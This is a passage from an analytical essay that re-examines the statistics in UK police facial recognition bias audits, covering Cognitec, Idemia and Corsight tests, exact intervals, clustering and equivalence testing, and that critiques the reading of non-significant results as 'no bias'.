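| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
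| 0.60, looser detection | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 33 | 18 |

Mansfield found a significant ethnic imbalance at 0.56 but none at 0.60 or above, and concluded that false matches in that higher range were equitable by gender, ethnicity and age. The report names no test for these counts, and exact tests give different results. For the seven people in the fourth row, the three-group version of Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.017 for ethnicity. The result for age is much stronger, with a p-value of about 0.0002, because all seven were aged 21 to 30, an age group that made up about a quarter of the subjects.

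The counts are too small to separate the effects of age and ethnicity, and the study did not publish counts for combinations of the two. Mansfield also allowed a system to count as equitable if a difference was inconsequential in practice. That may be true of a rate of 1 in 6,000, but it is a different argument from saying that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Cognitec and Idemia

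The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that police use to search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. With a threshold of 0.80, these were the rates for 180,000 reference images:

| Group | False positive identification rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1.1 |
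| Black | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 |

The difference between white subjects and the other two groups had a p-value below 0.001. A normal interval for the gap between Black and white subjects runs from about 2.5 to 8.4 percentage points, so there is clearly a disparity.

The ratio is much less certain. If only one person in a group of n has a false match, and that person's own rate is r, the group average is r/n and its standard error is also almost exactly r/n. The white figures fit this pattern, and the breakdown by gender points to a single white woman. If she had one false match among roughly 1,640 searches of white subjects, the exact interval for the white rate is 0.002% to 0.34%. The Black rate is nearly 140 times the measured white rate, but only 16 times the upper limit of that interval. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to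 use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, a figure that depends on the same white woman.

These rates describe the person in the submitted photograph, but the person at risk in a database search is the one whose custody image is wrongly returned as a match, usually someone from the same group. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who the top false candidates would be at a threshold of 0.70. It estimated that 37% would be Black women and 4% white men if each group were searched equally often. If searches were in proportion to arrests, 9% would be Black women and 29% white men.

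The replacement, made by Idemia, did much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that it found every true match and made no false ones at any threshold from 3052 to 3981. The report calls the software equitable at these settings because the rates do not vary. With no errors in 3,914 searches, the exact upper limit for the overall error rate is 0.09%. The limit is 0.34% for Black subjects, who account for roughly 1,080 of the searches.

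To study differences between groups, the testers lowered the threshold to 2010, where the overall rate was 5%. The rates were 6.3% for Asian, 6.6% for Black and 3.5% for white subjects (p = 0.088). This disparity is far smaller than Cognitec's, at a higher overall error rate. This is good evidence that the new software is better, but it does not establish that the remaining difference is zero.

### Seven alerts from three people

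The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the number of false alerts at several thresholds, so readers can compare exact intervals with Wald intervals.

| Threshold | False alerts in 3,988 passes | Wald interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 0.87% to 1.54% | 0.89% to 1.59% |
| 60 | 2 | −0.02% to 0.12% | 0.006% to 0.18% |
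| 63 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.09% |

With 48 events the choice of method hardly matters. With two, the upper limit of the Wald interval is a third too low.

Both kinds of interval are too narrow here because they treat passes as independent. The two alerts at threshold 60 came from one person. The seven alerts at threshold 55 came from an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman, and the published averages imply that the woman triggered five of them in her ten passes. Treating the seven alerts as independent, with six of them for Black subjects, would give a p-value of about 0.003 for an excess among Black subjects. The National Physical Laboratory counted by person and found a p-value of 0.24 for ethnicity. The second p-value is better because five alerts from one woman are weak evidence about other Black women.

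Clustering also affects the larger counts. At threshold 40 the overall rate was 2.93%, with a published standard error of 0.48 percentage points. If the passes were independent, the standard error would be 0.27 points. Clustering makes the variance about 3.2 times as large, so the 3,988 passes give about the same precision as 1,230 independent ones.

The 2026 report uses a different criterion for equitability, accepting a significant difference if it is inconsequential for the people affected. Its guide is a College of Policing recommendation that false alerts should be rarer than 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). At threshold 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was 0.27%, so the software failed. At threshold 55, it passed because the differences were not significant. But the estimate for Black women was 0.083%, just below the limit, with a standard error of the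 same size. Even a rough normal interval extends to 0.25%, so the test could not show that Black women's rate met the recommendation.

### From "not significant" to "no bias"

The testers' own wording is fairly careful. Mansfield argues that no one can require identical results for every group, because chance alone produces small differences, and therefore treats a difference that is not significant as equitable. The public statements go further. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the Idemia software "has no statistically significant bias". In its *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec results, the Home Office wrote more cautiously that the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance".

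Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes Pete Fussey, a University of Essex professor who once reviewed the Met's use of the technology, as saying that the Met's claims about the 2023 study rest on "just seven false matches" from a system that has analysed millions of faces. His main objection is sound, but the number is slightly wrong, since seven people had 12 false matches. The comparison with millions is also irrelevant, because precision depends on the number of errors and not on the share of Londoners tested. Here are the results for Black and white subjects at three thresholds, with Newcombe's interval for the gap in the share of people who had any false match.

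| Threshold | Black | White | Fisher p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0/111 | 0/170 | 1 | −2.2 to +3.3 points |
| 0.60, looser detection | 3/111 | 0/170 | 0.06 | −0.1 to +7.6 points |
| 0.56 | 22/111 | 3/170 | below 0.001 | +10.9 to +26.5 points |

Each row uses the same software and the same people. The difference becomes significant as the threshold falls because there are more errors to compare. A non-significant result at 0.60 would be expected from a fair system, but also from one that has the pattern seen at 0.56 and makes too few errors for the test to detect it.

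Results from street deployments have the same problem. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black. The Met said that the imbalance was not statistically significant and that the sample was very small. The exact interval for eight out of ten is 44% to 97%. A test of whether every passer-by had the same chance of a false alert would therefore give a significant result unless at least 44% of the people scanned were Black. The BBC does not report that percentage. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also produce the imbalance, even if the software had no fault.

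*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, describes a University of Cambridge study that tested the Corsight technology with 188 actors. Four of the six people with false matches were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample, and the researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The one-sided p-value is about 0.04, but the exact two-sided interval for four out of six, 22% to 96%, includes 25%. In the NPL's test of Corsight at threshold 55, two of the three people with false alerts were Black, which is the same proportion, but that result was read as equitable.

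### What gap the 2023 test could have detected

According to Fussey, the Met uses a threshold of 0.64. Mansfield recorded no false matches at that threshold. How informative that result is depends on the smallest disparity the study could have detected.

Suppose that white people never have false matches, which makes a disparity easiest to see. If k of the 111 Black subjects and none of the 170 white subjects have one, Fisher's p-value is

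$$\frac{\binom{111}{k}}{\binom{281}{k}}$$

This is 0.061 for k = 3 and 0.024 for k = 4, so at least four Black subjects must have false matches. For an 80% chance of reaching four, about 5% of Black people would have to get a false match in ten passes. If passes are independent, that is about 0.5% per pass against 178,000 images, or 1 in 3,600 against a watchlist of 10,000. If false matches cluster within people, the detectable rate per pass is higher.

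Mansfield put the overall rate at a threshold of 0.64 below 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The smallest disparity the study could reliably detect was thus about seven times that upper limit. If the true rates had been 1 in 10,000 for Black people and zero for white people, the study would have found a significant difference only about 13% of the time.

Mansfield gives the same upper limit of 0.004% at a threshold of 0.62, where there were two false matches. The rule of three supports that figure for zero false matches, but the corresponding limit for two is about 0.009%.

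### Testing that the gap is small

A test of difference starts from the assumption that the gap is zero and abandons it only if the data are hard to reconcile with that. With few errors they seldom are, so a small study favours the system. An equivalence test reverses the burden. The auditor states in advance the largest acceptable gap, δ, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large:

$$H_0: |p_1-p_2| \ge \delta$$

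The auditor rejects this hypothesis, and concludes that the gap is acceptable, only if two one-sided tests at the 5% level rule out gaps of +δ and −δ. This is equivalent to requiring that a 90% interval for the gap lie entirely between −δ and +δ. With few data, the interval is too wide to fit between these limits, so the system fails.

If the only concern is a disadvantage for Black people, a one-sided limit is enough. The gap cannot exceed the Black false match rate, so an upper limit for that rate is also an upper limit for the gap. Black subjects made about 1,110 passes in the 2023 study, with no false matches at a threshold of 0.64. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 0.27%, which scales to 0.015%, or 1 in 6,600, for a watchlist of 10,000.

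| Largest acceptable gap | Result at 0.64, if passes are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | the study shows that the gap is smaller |
| 1 in 5,000 | the study shows that the gap is smaller |
| 1 in 10,000 | the study cannot show it |

The result is therefore better evidence for the Met than Fussey suggests, if the claim is about absolute risk. A gap of 1 in 6,600 would mean about 150 extra false alerts per million passes by Black people. To rule out a gap of 1 in 10,000, the study would have needed about 1,680 error-free passes by Black subjects, or 168 people instead of 111.

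The limit is weaker if false matches cluster in particular people. If those people have false matches on two passes out of ten, as the one person at 0.62 did, zero affected people among 111 gives a limit of about 1 in 3,300. If both groups have zero errors, no analysis can show that their rates are equal in relative terms. Black people's rate could be ten times white people's, with both too low for the study to detect.

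### Decisions based on the results

The Cognitec findings had the clearest effect on policy, but it did not last. According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. On the NPL's good-quality photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false matches but lowered the share of true matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not say which threshold forces now use.

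In its *Summary*, the Home Office offers a defence that does not depend on statistics: a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every possible match, and forces treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. It also points to the new software, reissued guidance and an inspection by the police inspectorate. The NPL tested only the software, so its results don't show whether these checks catch the errors. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

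The courts have not examined the statistical evidence. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court upheld the Met's policy on live face recognition. Officers had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, after the system matched him with a photograph of his brother. But the claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion, and they did not develop discrimination as a separate challenge.

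### Many groups and many thresholds

Mansfield did not correct for testing many attributes, noting that stricter significance levels raise the chance of missing a real difference. The 2025 reports say no correction was needed, and the 2026 report says correction is outside its scope.

The Bonferroni correction also works with exact tests. The 2023 study has five settings with at least one false match and three attributes, which makes 15 tests, so a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/15, or 0.0033. At a threshold of 0.60, the age imbalance is easily significant but the ethnic imbalance is not. The ethnic imbalances at 0.58 and 0.56 are significant.

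When counts are small, correcting for multiple tests makes differences harder to detect. In the comparison of Black and white subjects, with no false matches among white subjects, significance at the corrected level requires seven affected Black subjects instead of four. The share of Black people with false matches would have to be about 8% instead of 5% for an 80% chance of detection. At a threshold of 0.62, only one person had a false match, so no exact test there could be significant, whatever that person's group. Robert Tarone showed in 1990 that tests that cannot reach significance need not count towards the correction. Excluding them leaves 12 tests and a corrected level of 0.0042, which six affected Black subjects would reach.

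Correcting for multiple tests would have made these audits easier to pass, because they count a non-significant result as equitable and a correction lowers the significance level. The Idemia report lists four tests at threshold 2010, and only the one for age is significant (p = 0.017). With a Bonferroni correction, the age result would no longer be significant, and the software would appear to have no demographic differences.

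The choice of comparison can matter as much as the correction for multiple comparisons. For Cognitec, the National Physical Laboratory compared white subjects with Asian and Black subjects combined. The same comparison for Idemia, calculated from the published averages and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.02, whereas the three-group test gave 0.088. Either test is reasonable, but the testers would have to choose one before seeing the data. An equivalence test that must succeed for every group needs no correction.

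### Shared reference images

Counting by person deals with repeated passes, but every search in a test also uses the same 180,000 or so photographs of about 116,000 people. If one of these people looks like many others, or has a poor photograph that matches widely, several subjects may falsely match the same image. This makes the errors of otherwise independent subjects dependent on each other.

A cluster bootstrap over subjects keeps the reference list fixed, so its interval accounts for variation among passers-by but not for a change to another police force's watchlist. To account for both, an auditor would also have to resample the people on the list, keeping all photographs of each person together. This requires a record of which subject matched which image. The NPL's reports do not include one, so outsiders cannot calculate how much resampling the list affects the interval.

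Mansfield adjusted for the make-up of the watchlist, using scores from the photograph searches to estimate rates for a list of 10,000 that reflects the Met's arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the estimates were 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, and below 1 in 10,000 for the other three groups. But only four subjects had a false match above 0.60 in those searches, and one of them matched five people on the list. The published breakdowns imply that the four were two Asian men, one Black man and one Black woman, so the estimates for Black men and Black women each come from a single person.
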